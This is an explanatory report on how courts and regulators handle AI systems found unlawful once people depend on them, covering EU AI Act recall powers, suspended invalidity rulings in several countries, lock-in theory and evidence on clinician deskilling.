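# Regulating AI systems that are found noncompliant after society already depends on them

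## Why an unlawful AI system is not always switched off

Courts and regulators sometimes find that an AI system breaks the law when hospitals, welfare offices, armies or millions of private users already rely on it. The system may have a safety defect, or it may have been trained on data the maker had no right to use. Sometimes the software is fine, but the statute that allowed a public agency to run it is unconstitutional. A *noncompliant system* is one that a court or regulator has found to break the law, or whose legal basis a court has found invalid.

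Authorities often hold back from switching off an unlawful AI system because of *dependence*, the state in which stopping a system would cause serious loss because no adequate substitute is ready. For example, a benefits office may sort claims with software and no longer employ the caseworkers who once did it by hand. If a judge stops the software, claimants may go unpaid within days, but if it keeps running, the office will go on treating people unlawfully, quite possibly the same people. Courts and legislatures handle such cases mostly with legal tools they developed before AI, for statutes, permits and ordinary products.

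### The ordinary rule

The default rule for a law that conflicts with a constitution is strict. Under section 52(1) of Canada's constitution, such a law is "of no force or effect". The Department of Justice Canada, in *Section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982*, explains that a court that finds a conflict must declare it, and has no discretion to leave the law in force and remedy its effects case by case. Section 172 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, in Acts Online's edition, also requires South African courts to declare such laws invalid. Acting Judge Jappie (2015), writing for a unanimous Constitutional Court in *Cross-Border Road Transport Agency v Central African Road Services (Pty) Ltd*, explained that unless a court orders otherwise, the law was invalid from the moment it was promulgated, so anything officials did under it is also open to challenge.

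A similar logic applies to official decisions. When a US court finds that an agency acted unlawfully, it usually cancels the agency's decision, a remedy called *vacatur*.

Product law has its own version of the rule, which the EU's AI Act applies to AI. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a national market surveillance authority (the office that polices product safety) to evaluate an AI system that it has reason to think presents a risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the responsible company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less where other EU product law requires. If the company does not act adequately by then, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. *Article 20* (European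 Commission) will also require providers of high-risk systems to act without being ordered to. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty starts only in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

So even the ordinary rule for products is softer than the one for laws, since repair is an option from the start. Both rules assume there is something to go back to. In the South African case, the invalid regulations had raised the permit fees that cross-border hauliers paid. When those regulations lost force, the fees in the older regulations, which were still on the books, applied again at no cost. The old fee table was a perfect *fallback*. A fallback is whatever can do the work when the system is off, such as an older version, another supplier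 or trained staff. An agency that has replaced its staff with software may not have one.

### Where the rule meets reliance

Constitutional courts faced this problem with statutes long before it arose with AI. According to Jappie's judgment, South African courts were given the power to soften a finding of invalidity because the country's new constitution came into force while many old laws that were inconsistent with it were still in place. Striking them all down, along with everything done under them, could have produced a "legislative vacuum and chaotic conditions". Section 172 therefore lets a court suspend its declaration of invalidity, for any period and on any conditions, so that the responsible authority can correct the defect.

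A recent AI example shows the same strain in a single announcement. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at once. He also gave agencies six months to phase them out. As Nextgov reported in *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), replacing the tools could take several months or longer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meanwhile announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security, without explaining why such a risk could stay in classified networks for another half year. The two positions are hard to hold together. If the software was dangerous, six months was too long, and if agencies needed six months, they depended on it. (No court or regulator had found Claude itself to break any law, so it was not a noncompliant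 system. The dependence was real all the same.)

### Three situations

How much time is justified, and who can end the breach, turns on what exactly is unlawful.

The clearest public-law case is a government system whose authorising statute is invalid. Suppose a parliament passes a statute that lets the tax office score citizens for fraud risk, and a court strikes it down because it intrudes too far on privacy. The scoring software may be accurate and secure, but retraining it cannot make it lawful. Only parliament can supply a valid legal basis, so the timetable for a replacement depends on how quickly parliament legislates.

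When the system itself breaches a rule on safety, data or rights, however, whoever built or runs it has to fix it, and the time needed depends on the defect. The breaches that authorities must identify under Article 79 include prohibited practices, a high-risk system's failure to meet the Act's technical requirements, and missing transparency measures, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A company might add a missing notice in days. Unlawful training data is harder to fix because the company has already trained the model on it, and deleting the data from a server does not change the model.

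Finally, a new rule can make a system unlawful when it is already in use. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A provider affected by such a rule may have complied with the Act until the rule took effect, and can ask for time on grounds of fair notice, whether or not anyone depends on the system. It may still have been breaking other laws, according to the amending regulation. Wide use can also count against a system. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council gave the "widespread use" of these systems as a reason for banning them.

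One system can be in more than one of these positions. If the tax office had also trained its software on data it held unlawfully, a new statute would supply the missing legal basis but would not remedy the unlawful use of data.

### Provider, deployer, withdrawal, recall

The AI Act's terms are useful well beyond Europe because they distinguish the company that supplies a system from the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as one that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool is a deployer, while an agency that builds a tool for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

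*Withdrawal* is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". *Recall* is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers already have it. A hospital that installed a system last year can therefore keep using it after a withdrawal, but not after a recall.

These definitions fit physical goods better than hosted models. Many AI systems run on the provider's computers, and customers send queries over the internet. For these systems, cutting off supply is nearly the same as ending use, and the provider can do both remotely in minutes. The definition of recall also mentions only deployers, so, read literally, it leaves out people who use a chatbot at home.

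### Who can order a stop, and what the order reaches

A constitutional court can strike down the law that authorizes an AI system, but it can do little else. In Canada, only superior courts can formally invalidate legislation. A lower tribunal can only treat an unconstitutional law as invalid in the case before it, according to the Department of Justice Canada. Even when a court formally invalidates the law, the software stays installed. The government agency that relied on the law loses its authority to act on the software's output, but a private company that runs the same product under another law can keep using it.

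Courts (specialised administrative courts in much of Europe, ordinary federal courts in the United States) can review particular official decisions to buy, deploy or ban an AI system. They can order a halt to a system's use or lift one. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's sweeping measures against Anthropic were unlawful and that vacatur and an injunction were appropriate. The court left the defence department free to choose another supplier.

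Market surveillance authorities can use withdrawal to stop an AI system's supply and recall to stop its use. The European Commission holds these powers for general-purpose models, on which many different products can be built. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model.

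Data protection authorities can also act on the data and the trained model. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, advises that an authority that finds a breach may fine the company, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully (EDPB, 2024). Where partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, has already used this remedy. Its settlement with the company Everalbum required the deletion, within ninety days, of every model or algorithm developed with illegally collected user data, and the company reported in January 2022 that it had complied (Mintz, 2024). The commission may since have become less willing to issue such orders. In Law360's *US FTC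 could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador says deletions are widely seen as "the more extreme measures".

Private claimants can only ask for a remedy, and what they can achieve depends on whom they ask. For example, a person can, under certain conditions, request the deletion of personal data that a company processed unlawfully. If a company persuades a court to strike down a regulation, as the South African hauliers did, the rule changes for everyone.

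The executive acts partly as a customer, by telling its agencies to stop using a product, and partly through powers such as export control. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the models would need a licence even for transfers within the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

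These powers have gaps. The AI Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that this exclusion survived the July changes. A market surveillance authority therefore cannot use the Act to recall a targeting system that an army uses only for military purposes. A finding against a developer also does not automatically bind its customers. If one company trained a model unlawfully and another deploys it, the EDPB wants authorities to judge each company's conduct separately and to ask whether the deployer checked where the model came from. Once a court or regulator has publicly found the breach, the deployer can hardly claim not to have known about it.

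### The range of responses

The responses range from destroying a model to exempting it. The order below only roughly reflects severity, since a ten-year phase-out can be gentler than a six-month transition order.

| Response | Effect on the system |
|---|---|
| Model deletion | The provider destroys the trained model. |
| Recall | Deployers lose the use of systems they already have. |
| Immediate invalidity or vacatur | The law or decision behind the system loses effect at once. |
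| Withdrawal | Further supply stops; existing deployers may carry on. |
| Phase-out | Use may continue until a set date and then ends. |
| Transition order | The system runs for a limited time, on conditions, while a lawful replacement takes shape. |
| Suspended invalidity | The law is invalid, but the ruling takes effect only on a set date. |
| Compliance deadline | The system runs while its provider or deployer repairs the breach. |
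| Stay or delayed injunction | The court postpones the order to stop, usually during an appeal. |
| Remand without vacatur | The agency must repair its decision, which stays in effect meanwhile. |
| Grandfathering | Systems already in use escape the new rule, permanently or for a period. |

A fine can accompany most of these. A fine alone leaves the system running.

### Relief for whom?

Every response in the table from phase-out downwards gives somebody more time, but arguments about whether to grant it are often unclear about who that is. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool in good faith needs time to replace it, for its patients' sake as well as its own. The provider that trained the tool unlawfully also wants more time and will cite the patients' needs to get it, but it would also use that time to collect licence fees and sign new customers.

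The two kinds of relief can often be separated. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article on the deletion of unlawfully built models, traces that remedy to the principles that nobody may profit from their own wrong and that the law should protect consumers from mass harm. The first principle does not prevent giving the hospital a few months, but it is a strong reason to stop the provider from selling the tool to new customers. Withdrawal without recall does roughly that, but it does not help the people whose data went into the model or those whom the tool misdiagnoses.

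Cases against public bodies are harder, because the institution that broke the law also provides the service people rely on. The judge who first heard the South African permit case refused to order refunds of certain fees, partly because the transport agency had been effectively bankrupt before the fee increase and would probably collapse if it had to repay. He also suspended the invalidity of the regulations for six months so that the minister and the agency could redo them properly. This helped the agency at the expense of the hauliers who had just won their case. The minister then missed the deadline, and the agency asked for the invalidity to count only from the day the suspension ended. The Constitutional Court refused. On Jappie's reading, the agency's finances had been a reason to consider a suspension, but they did not protect it from the ordinary consequences once the suspension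 lapsed.

Regulators' criteria can also mix the two. The EDPB suggests that authorities judge whether a corrective measure is proportionate by weighing the risks to the people whose data is at stake, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. Financial feasibility is mostly the concern of the company that broke the rule. The list does not include the hospital's need for a working tool, but it is open-ended, so an authority could add it.

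## How reliance on an AI system builds up and how it is measured

A hospital that asks a court for more time with a noncompliant AI tool will say it cannot manage without the tool. Often only the hospital and its supplier know whether that is true, and both want to keep the tool running. To test the claim, a judge or regulator needs to know how dependence arises and what evidence it leaves.

### How a system becomes hard to stop

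Technical integration is the easiest cause of reliance to see. A benefits office might start by using software to sort claims, then connect it to the payment system, and later let the housing department read its results. Switching off the sorting software would then interrupt payments and housing support too. A regulator can ask for access logs to see which other programs send data to the system or read from it.

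Loss of staff and skills is harder to spot. Caseworkers leave or move to other tasks, and those who stay get out of practice. Payroll records show the departures but can miss the reassignments and the lost practice. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records. Most employers in the affected occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, yet two years after ChatGPT's launch the study could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Employers had, however, changed how they organised tasks. A regulator would learn more by asking how many employees have done the job without the software in the past year, and how well they did it.

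Certification can also tie an organisation to a system. Suppose an assessor has certified a scanner with a particular image-reading model inside it, and the hospital has written its procedures and trained its staff around that combination. Replacing the model may require a new assessment and new training, even if the new model is better. A regulator can measure this dependence by counting the certificates that name the system and finding out how long assessors usually take to issue a new one.

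Users' habits create reliance that does not appear in any contract. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes employees who use free public chatbots even where company policy forbids it. A list of approved software would omit these tools, but network traffic or an anonymous survey might reveal them.

When everyone buys from one supplier, the nearest substitute disappears. Buyers may not notice, because two products with different names can run on the same model or network. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide in November 2025. Regulators can ask each vendor whose model and whose servers its product uses. Large buyers are exposed too. The US defence department had Claude on classified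 networks when the government turned against its maker.

Reliance also includes money already committed to long licences, termination fees or data centres. Contracts and accounts show it clearly, and owners will certainly bring it up, but it deserves less weight than other forms of reliance because money already spent is gone whether or not the system keeps running. Writing it off harms the public mainly when the loss would end the service, as the judge feared refunds would in the South African permit case.

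### The Collingridge dilemma

Most of these traces appear only once people already rely on the system. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the wider problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge gave the example of the car. In 1908 it was still easy to change how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Now the harms are obvious, but change is hard because so many other technologies have developed around the car that changing one means changing the rest.

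Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, and thought many small units left more room to change course than a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies.

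Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and people who cannot predict a technology's harms also cannot tell how much corrigibility to buy. He answers that foresight is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. An agency that buys software to make decisions about citizens is closer to the 1990 case. It cannot know what a court will object to, but it can expect challenges, and that seems reason enough to pay for some fallback.

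The dilemma only partly fits noncompliant systems. If a company trained a model on data it held unlawfully, the breach existed from the start, and an inspector could have found it then. Control comes late in such cases because nobody looked or because litigation took years.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Collingridge explained why late control is expensive. The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a mechanism by which one technology gets so far ahead that its rivals decline. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published a later version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

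Arthur imagines two technologies, A and B, that both get better as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Half the buyers start out preferring A and half start out preferring B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good.

In a hypothetical example, each buyer values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 6, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

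1. The first buyers all take their favourites. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each sale, as if by the toss of a coin.
2. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead is larger than the initial preference divided by the gain per adopter, which is (10 − 6) ÷ 1 = 4. The same holds in reverse for buyers who prefer A.
3. Sooner or later, chance gives one technology a lead of 5. Suppose it is A. Both kinds of buyer now choose A, and the lead grows with every sale.
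4. At that moment, buyers who prefer B value A only 1 point more, so a subsidy of 2 points on B would win them back. After another hundred sales A leads by 105, and the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

In the model, A is not inherently better than B. With these numbers B had an even chance of winning, and even an observer who knew every buyer's preferences could not have predicted the result. Arthur concluded that once a market has locked in, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, while a large one shifts the whole market to it. His historical examples include the US colour television system and the programming language FORTRAN. Engineers had good reasons to adopt each, but users and surrounding equipment then adapted to them, and better alternatives could not get started.

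The model simplifies by assuming that buyers never switch, suppliers never change their prices, and the benefits of wider use never run out. Arthur acknowledged that two technologies can share a market if those benefits level off. Economists use "lock-in" more narrowly than this report uses "dependence". A FindLaw entry on path dependence applies the term only to cases where people are stuck with something inferior although they know of better options and could switch cheaply. Dependence, as used here, also includes cases such as a hospital that relies heavily on the best tool available.

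A regulator that can order a recall does not need subsidies to draw buyers away, so lock-in does not defeat the order. However, the model implies that an adequate substitute may not be ready after a recall, because if everyone chose A years ago, nobody has been improving B.

### What happens without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each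 centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

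This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. That freed capacity, so the four centres took more people from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was below the rate from before they had any AI, though the gap could be chance. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

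Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied a situation closer to a regulator's, because they took the AI away altogether. They tracked how often thirteen Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
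|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Their trial also has weaknesses, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group had gained up to two years of practice by then, which could mask a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A hospital that tells a court its doctors can no longer work without AI should therefore provide data on its own doctors.

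Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023, which followed an order from the country's data protection authority, is the closest thing to a test of a shutdown order outside medicine. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied its effect on programmers in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), using data on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), experienced developers were slower at simple tasks such as debugging during the ban but no less productive overall, while less experienced developers produced more and better work. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that the study covered only a short period, and that programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests) during the ban. ChatGPT was only a few months old and programmers had hardly begun to arrange their work around it, so the result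 is a poor guide to what a ban would do now.

Some workers learn from the AI. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studies customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI tool. When software outages cut off the suggestions, the agents still did better than they had before they started using it.

Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others, and accepted lower standards in the rest. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due. Some turned to other people for help, and two found this more useful than the AI. The study recruited people who already scored as dependent, so it cannot show how common such dependence is. It does show that a short outage can hide the harm a longer one would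 cause, because a worker loses little by postponing a report for four days but cannot postpone everything for four months.

Outage statistics are not enough to measure reliance on an AI system, because they rise with the number of users as well as the number of faults, and they do not measure what anyone lost. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites counts from Downdetector, a site where users report faults. ChatGPT drew roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, and Claude drew 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026.

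Users can also become attached to one particular model. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional attachment alongside practical reliance. OpenAI encountered both in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. A capable substitute was available for most office tasks from the first day, so there was little dependence in the strict sense. The protest still changed the company's timetable, and a regulator who recalls a popular chatbot should expect similar protests.

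### Four measures of dependence

A court could use four quantities to compare claims of dependence. The last column of the table gives their values for a hypothetical benefits office.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day of outage | The harm that each further day without the system causes, after the fallback has done what it can | €30,000 on day 1; €300,000 on day 10 |
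| Share of work with a tested fallback | The share of the normal workload that the fallback handled to an acceptable standard in a recent test with the system off | 40% |
| Replacement time | The time needed to move all work that relies on the system to a lawful substitute | 60 days |
| Downstream systems affected | The number of other systems that stop or produce errors within a set time of the shutdown, say a week | 3 |

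An owner who wants more time to comply has a reason to exaggerate the loss from shutting the system down and the time needed to replace it. The share of the system's work that a fallback has handled in tests is harder to distort, because a regulator can watch the tests. An untested fallback should count as zero, even if the plan for it looks good.

Suppose an office uses software to sort 10,000 claims a day, and a court finds that it wrongly flags 2% of them as suspicious. In a test with the software off, caseworkers and an older program sorted 4,000 claims a day. A shutdown would therefore leave 6,000 claims unsorted on the first day. If each waiting claim costs the claimant €5 a day, that day's loss is €30,000. By the tenth day, 60,000 claims are waiting and the daily loss is €300,000, an increase that a single average would not show.

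Every ten days, the office can finish training enough staff to handle another 1,000 claims a day, so it needs 60 days to replace the software completely. Three other systems read the software's results. Staff can type decisions into two of them by hand, but the third, which renews rent subsidies, accepts only files that the software produces. The court therefore needs to know which systems are affected as well as how many.

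If the court stops the software at once, a backlog of 210,000 claims, or three weeks of normal work, builds up over the 60 days. If it lets the software sort only the claims that staff cannot yet take, nobody waits, but the software handles those 210,000 claims unlawfully and wrongly flags about 4,200 of them. Which is worse depends on whether a flag merely leads to a request for one more document or freezes a payment, which can make someone lose their home.

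The size of this dilemma depends most on the share of claims the fallback handled in the test. If that share had been 80%, the office would need 20 days to replace the software, and only 30,000 claims would either wait or go through the unlawful system.

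## Suspended invalidity: laws struck down but kept in force for a time

In the benefits-office example, a judge could let the software sort only the claims that staff could not yet handle. A constitutional court has less precise remedies because it rules only on the law behind the software. It can strike down that law immediately, or it can suspend the invalidity, which keeps the law in force until a set date.

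Take the tax office that scores citizens for fraud risk under a statute that intrudes too far on privacy. A suspension would work roughly like this:

1. The court decides which part of the statute conflicts with the constitution. If only one clause is at fault, the office may be able to go on scoring some people under the rest.
2. It asks what would go wrong if that clause lost force today. Inconvenience to the tax office is not enough.
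3. It sets a date, often six to twelve months away, by which parliament can pass a valid law.
4. It may limit what the office can do until then, for example by allowing it to score only large returns.
5. It may exempt the person who brought the case, so that the office has to stop scoring her immediately.
6. If parliament passes a new law in time, the office works under that. If parliament does nothing, the clause loses force on the date and the office must stop, unless the court grants more time.

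### Canada: from legal chaos to a burden on the government

Canada's Supreme Court first used suspended invalidity in an emergency. From 1890 the province of Manitoba passed nearly all its statutes in English only, although the constitution required both English and French. In the Manitoba Language Rights Reference of 1985, the court held that these statutes were invalid. That ruling alone would have left the province with almost no written law, so the court deemed the statutes valid for the minimum time Manitoba needed to translate, re-enact, print and publish them. It relied partly on a 1955 decision in which Pakistani judges accepted emergency measures to save a mass of invalid laws.

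Later cases involved much smaller gaps in the law. In *Swain* (1991) the court struck down a rule that automatically detained anyone acquitted by reason of insanity, but kept it in force for six months so that dangerous people would not all go free at once. In *Schachter* (1992) the court said a ruling could be suspended when immediate invalidity would endanger the public, when it would threaten the rule of law, or when the law was "underinclusive", meaning that it gave a benefit to some people and wrongly left out others. Striking down an underinclusive law at once would take the benefit away from everyone who has it and give the claimant nothing.

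The current test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. G* (2020). Ontario required people to register with the police and report every year if a court had convicted them of a sexual offence or found them not criminally responsible for one because of a mental disorder. Convicted people could get off the register in several ways, but those found not criminally responsible could not, even after a review board had released them unconditionally because they no longer posed a significant risk. One of them, known as G, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court agreed that it discriminated on the basis of mental disability.

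Before the ruling, the Asper Centre (2020), a constitutional rights centre at the University of Toronto, told the court that suspensions must be justified and reconciled with effective remedies. Under the majority's test, the government must show that immediate invalidity would endanger a "compelling public interest" that outweighs both prompt compliance with the constitution and a prompt remedy for the people whose rights the law violates. The suspension should be long enough for a diligent legislature to act, but each further day of violation weighs against a longer suspension. Claimants should normally be exempt from the suspension because they spend their own time and money challenging a law that also harms others.

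In G's case the majority upheld a twelve-month suspension that a lower court had ordered. It accepted that the register helped police to prevent and investigate sexual offences, and that people found not criminally responsible were statistically more likely to offend than the general population. But review boards do not unconditionally release those who pose the highest risk, so the danger was limited. The majority also wanted to give the legislature room to design a new scheme. G, who had lived for 17 years without further trouble, came off the register at once, while others in his position had to wait.

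Three judges disagreed with parts of this. Justice Rowe thought the majority's principles were too vague to guide anyone, and feared that suspensions would keep varying with "the length of the Chancellor's foot", an old jibe about judges who decide by personal taste. He thought a court may keep an invalid law in force only if striking it down immediately would violate another constitutional principle. Justices Côté and Brown accepted the suspension but would have refused G his exemption, because they thought it exceeded judges' limited role in relation to the legislature.

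The court has used the power sparingly in recent years. According to a plain-language summary by the Supreme Court of Canada (2020), the court had not itself granted a suspension since *Carter*, more than five years earlier.

For AI systems, the burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the Canadian test. A government that has never tested a fallback for a system will have trouble showing that shutting it down would endanger a compelling public interest.

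### Hong Kong: who answers for the meantime

A suspension leaves open whether officials act lawfully while it lasts. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal answered this most clearly in *Koo Sze Yiu and Leung Kwok Hung v Chief Executive* (2006), a case about secret surveillance by the police and other agencies.

Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, lets authorities inspect private communications only "in accordance with legal procedures". The authorities had been relying on a broad telecommunications provision from 1963 and, from August 2005, on an executive order. Two political activists who believed they were being watched went to court. On 9 February 2006 a judge held that the executive order did not count as "legal procedures" and that the 1963 provision was unconstitutional so far as it gave access to the contents of messages. But at the government's request, he declared both "valid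 and of legal effect" for six months.

The Court of Final Appeal set that last part aside in July. Justice Bokhary explained that an order of *temporary validity* lets officials keep acting under the unconstitutional law and shields them from legal liability for it. He left open whether Hong Kong's courts could ever make such an order, but this case was far less serious than Manitoba's, where striking down the invalid laws would have left the province with almost no statutes. The court instead postponed its declarations until the end of the same six months. In the meantime, the government could carry on without contravening any declaration in force, but anyone whose rights it violated could still bring a claim. The lawyer for one of the activists had told the court that being able to bring a claim was what mattered to his client.

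Justice Mason added that a court needs a much weaker case of necessity to postpone declaring a law invalid than to make an invalid law temporarily valid. That seems right, since postponement takes less away from the people affected.

The judges also considered a fallback. Hong Kong had passed a statute on intercepting communications in 1997 but never brought it into force, and the activists suggested using it. The court declined for three reasons. The statute was incomplete, because it covered only post and telecommunications. It was not ready, because the rules needed to make it workable could take considerable time. Another part of the case had also already established that the government was entitled not to bring it into force.

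Officials soon interpreted the ruling more broadly than the legislature's lawyers did. The Hong Kong Government's *Interception of Communications and Covert Surveillance* (2006) told legislators that agencies were "therefore permitted" to continue surveillance until 8 August. The legislature's legal staff replied in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Paper for the Bills Committee on Interception of Communications and Surveillance Bill* (2006) that the court had said only that officials who continued would not be contravening a declaration in force, and had not given them permission. Officials who heard only the Government's version might not have realised that they could still be sued.

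Canadian courts do not draw this line so sharply, and Justice Mason read their suspensions as equivalent to temporary validity. The difference can determine whether someone goes to prison. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the offence of living on the avails of sex work but suspended its ruling for a year. In *R. v. Albashir* (2021), prosecutors had charged two men after that year ended for things they had done during it. The trial judge threw out the charges because the offence was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held that the men could be convicted, since its earlier ruling had changed the law only from the end of the suspension.

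A Canadian government may have to pay damages for passing an unconstitutional law. The Supreme Court has held that damages must remain possible where declaring the law invalid would not alone compensate people or deter future breaches, according to Law360's *No absolute immunity for government from lawsuits over unconstitutional legislation*.

### Germany: the Hesse and Hamburg ruling

German police data analysis is the closest precedent for AI. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a platform made by the US company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. The platform combines data from separate systems, including criminal records, case files, telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. Trained officers use it to look for links between people, places and objects. Hesse did not create a specific legal basis for it until 2018, when it added section 25a to the state's police act.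 Hamburg adopted a law with nearly the same wording in 2019 but had not yet used it.

GFF, a German civil liberties group, brought complaints against both laws. In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that police may in principle analyse data automatically. But the more data a law lets them use, and the more powerful the methods it allows, the stronger their grounds for each search must be. The two laws limited neither data nor methods, so the court required at least an *identifiable danger* to something as important as life or liberty. This roughly means that facts point to a particular kind of harm in the foreseeable future. Both laws instead allowed searches to prevent crime in any "justified" individual case that involved an offence on a long list.

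Hesse said its officers were more cautious in practice, searching only after a crime or suspected crime, and only if they expected similar crimes to follow. The court still struck down the law. Its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains that judges must assess what a law allows, even where the necessary technology is not yet available. This law's wording would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person is.

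The ruling applied only to searches to prevent crime, so police could still use hessenDATA to avert a danger to life, liberty or valuable property. At the hearing, Hesse's interior ministry said 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent crime. Immediate invalidity would therefore have left the software running but removed the legal basis for about six-sevenths of its use.

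An unconstitutional law in Germany is normally void from the start. The court can keep one in force for a time if immediate invalidity would remove the legal basis for protecting "exceptionally significant interests" of the public, and if those interests outweigh the rights at stake. It let Hesse's provision stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest because the legislature might consider the power important, the power mattered for the police's preventive work, and officers had not used its more far-reaching possibilities. It declared Hamburg's provision void at once because nothing suggested that the police there planned to use the power in the short or medium term.

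So the court treated two nearly identical laws differently because one state's police were already using theirs. This could encourage governments to deploy a legally doubtful system early, in the hope that a court will let them keep using it. The court's third reason reduces this risk, because a police force that had used every capability the software offered would have had a weaker claim to more time.

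In its short explanation of the delay, the court also does not measure how much officers depended on the system. It does not estimate how many of the 12,000 cases they could have handled with ordinary searches, or how long that would have taken. The state governments had argued that such information is hard to find with a conventional search, especially under time pressure. That may well be true, but a system's owner can be expected to make such a claim.

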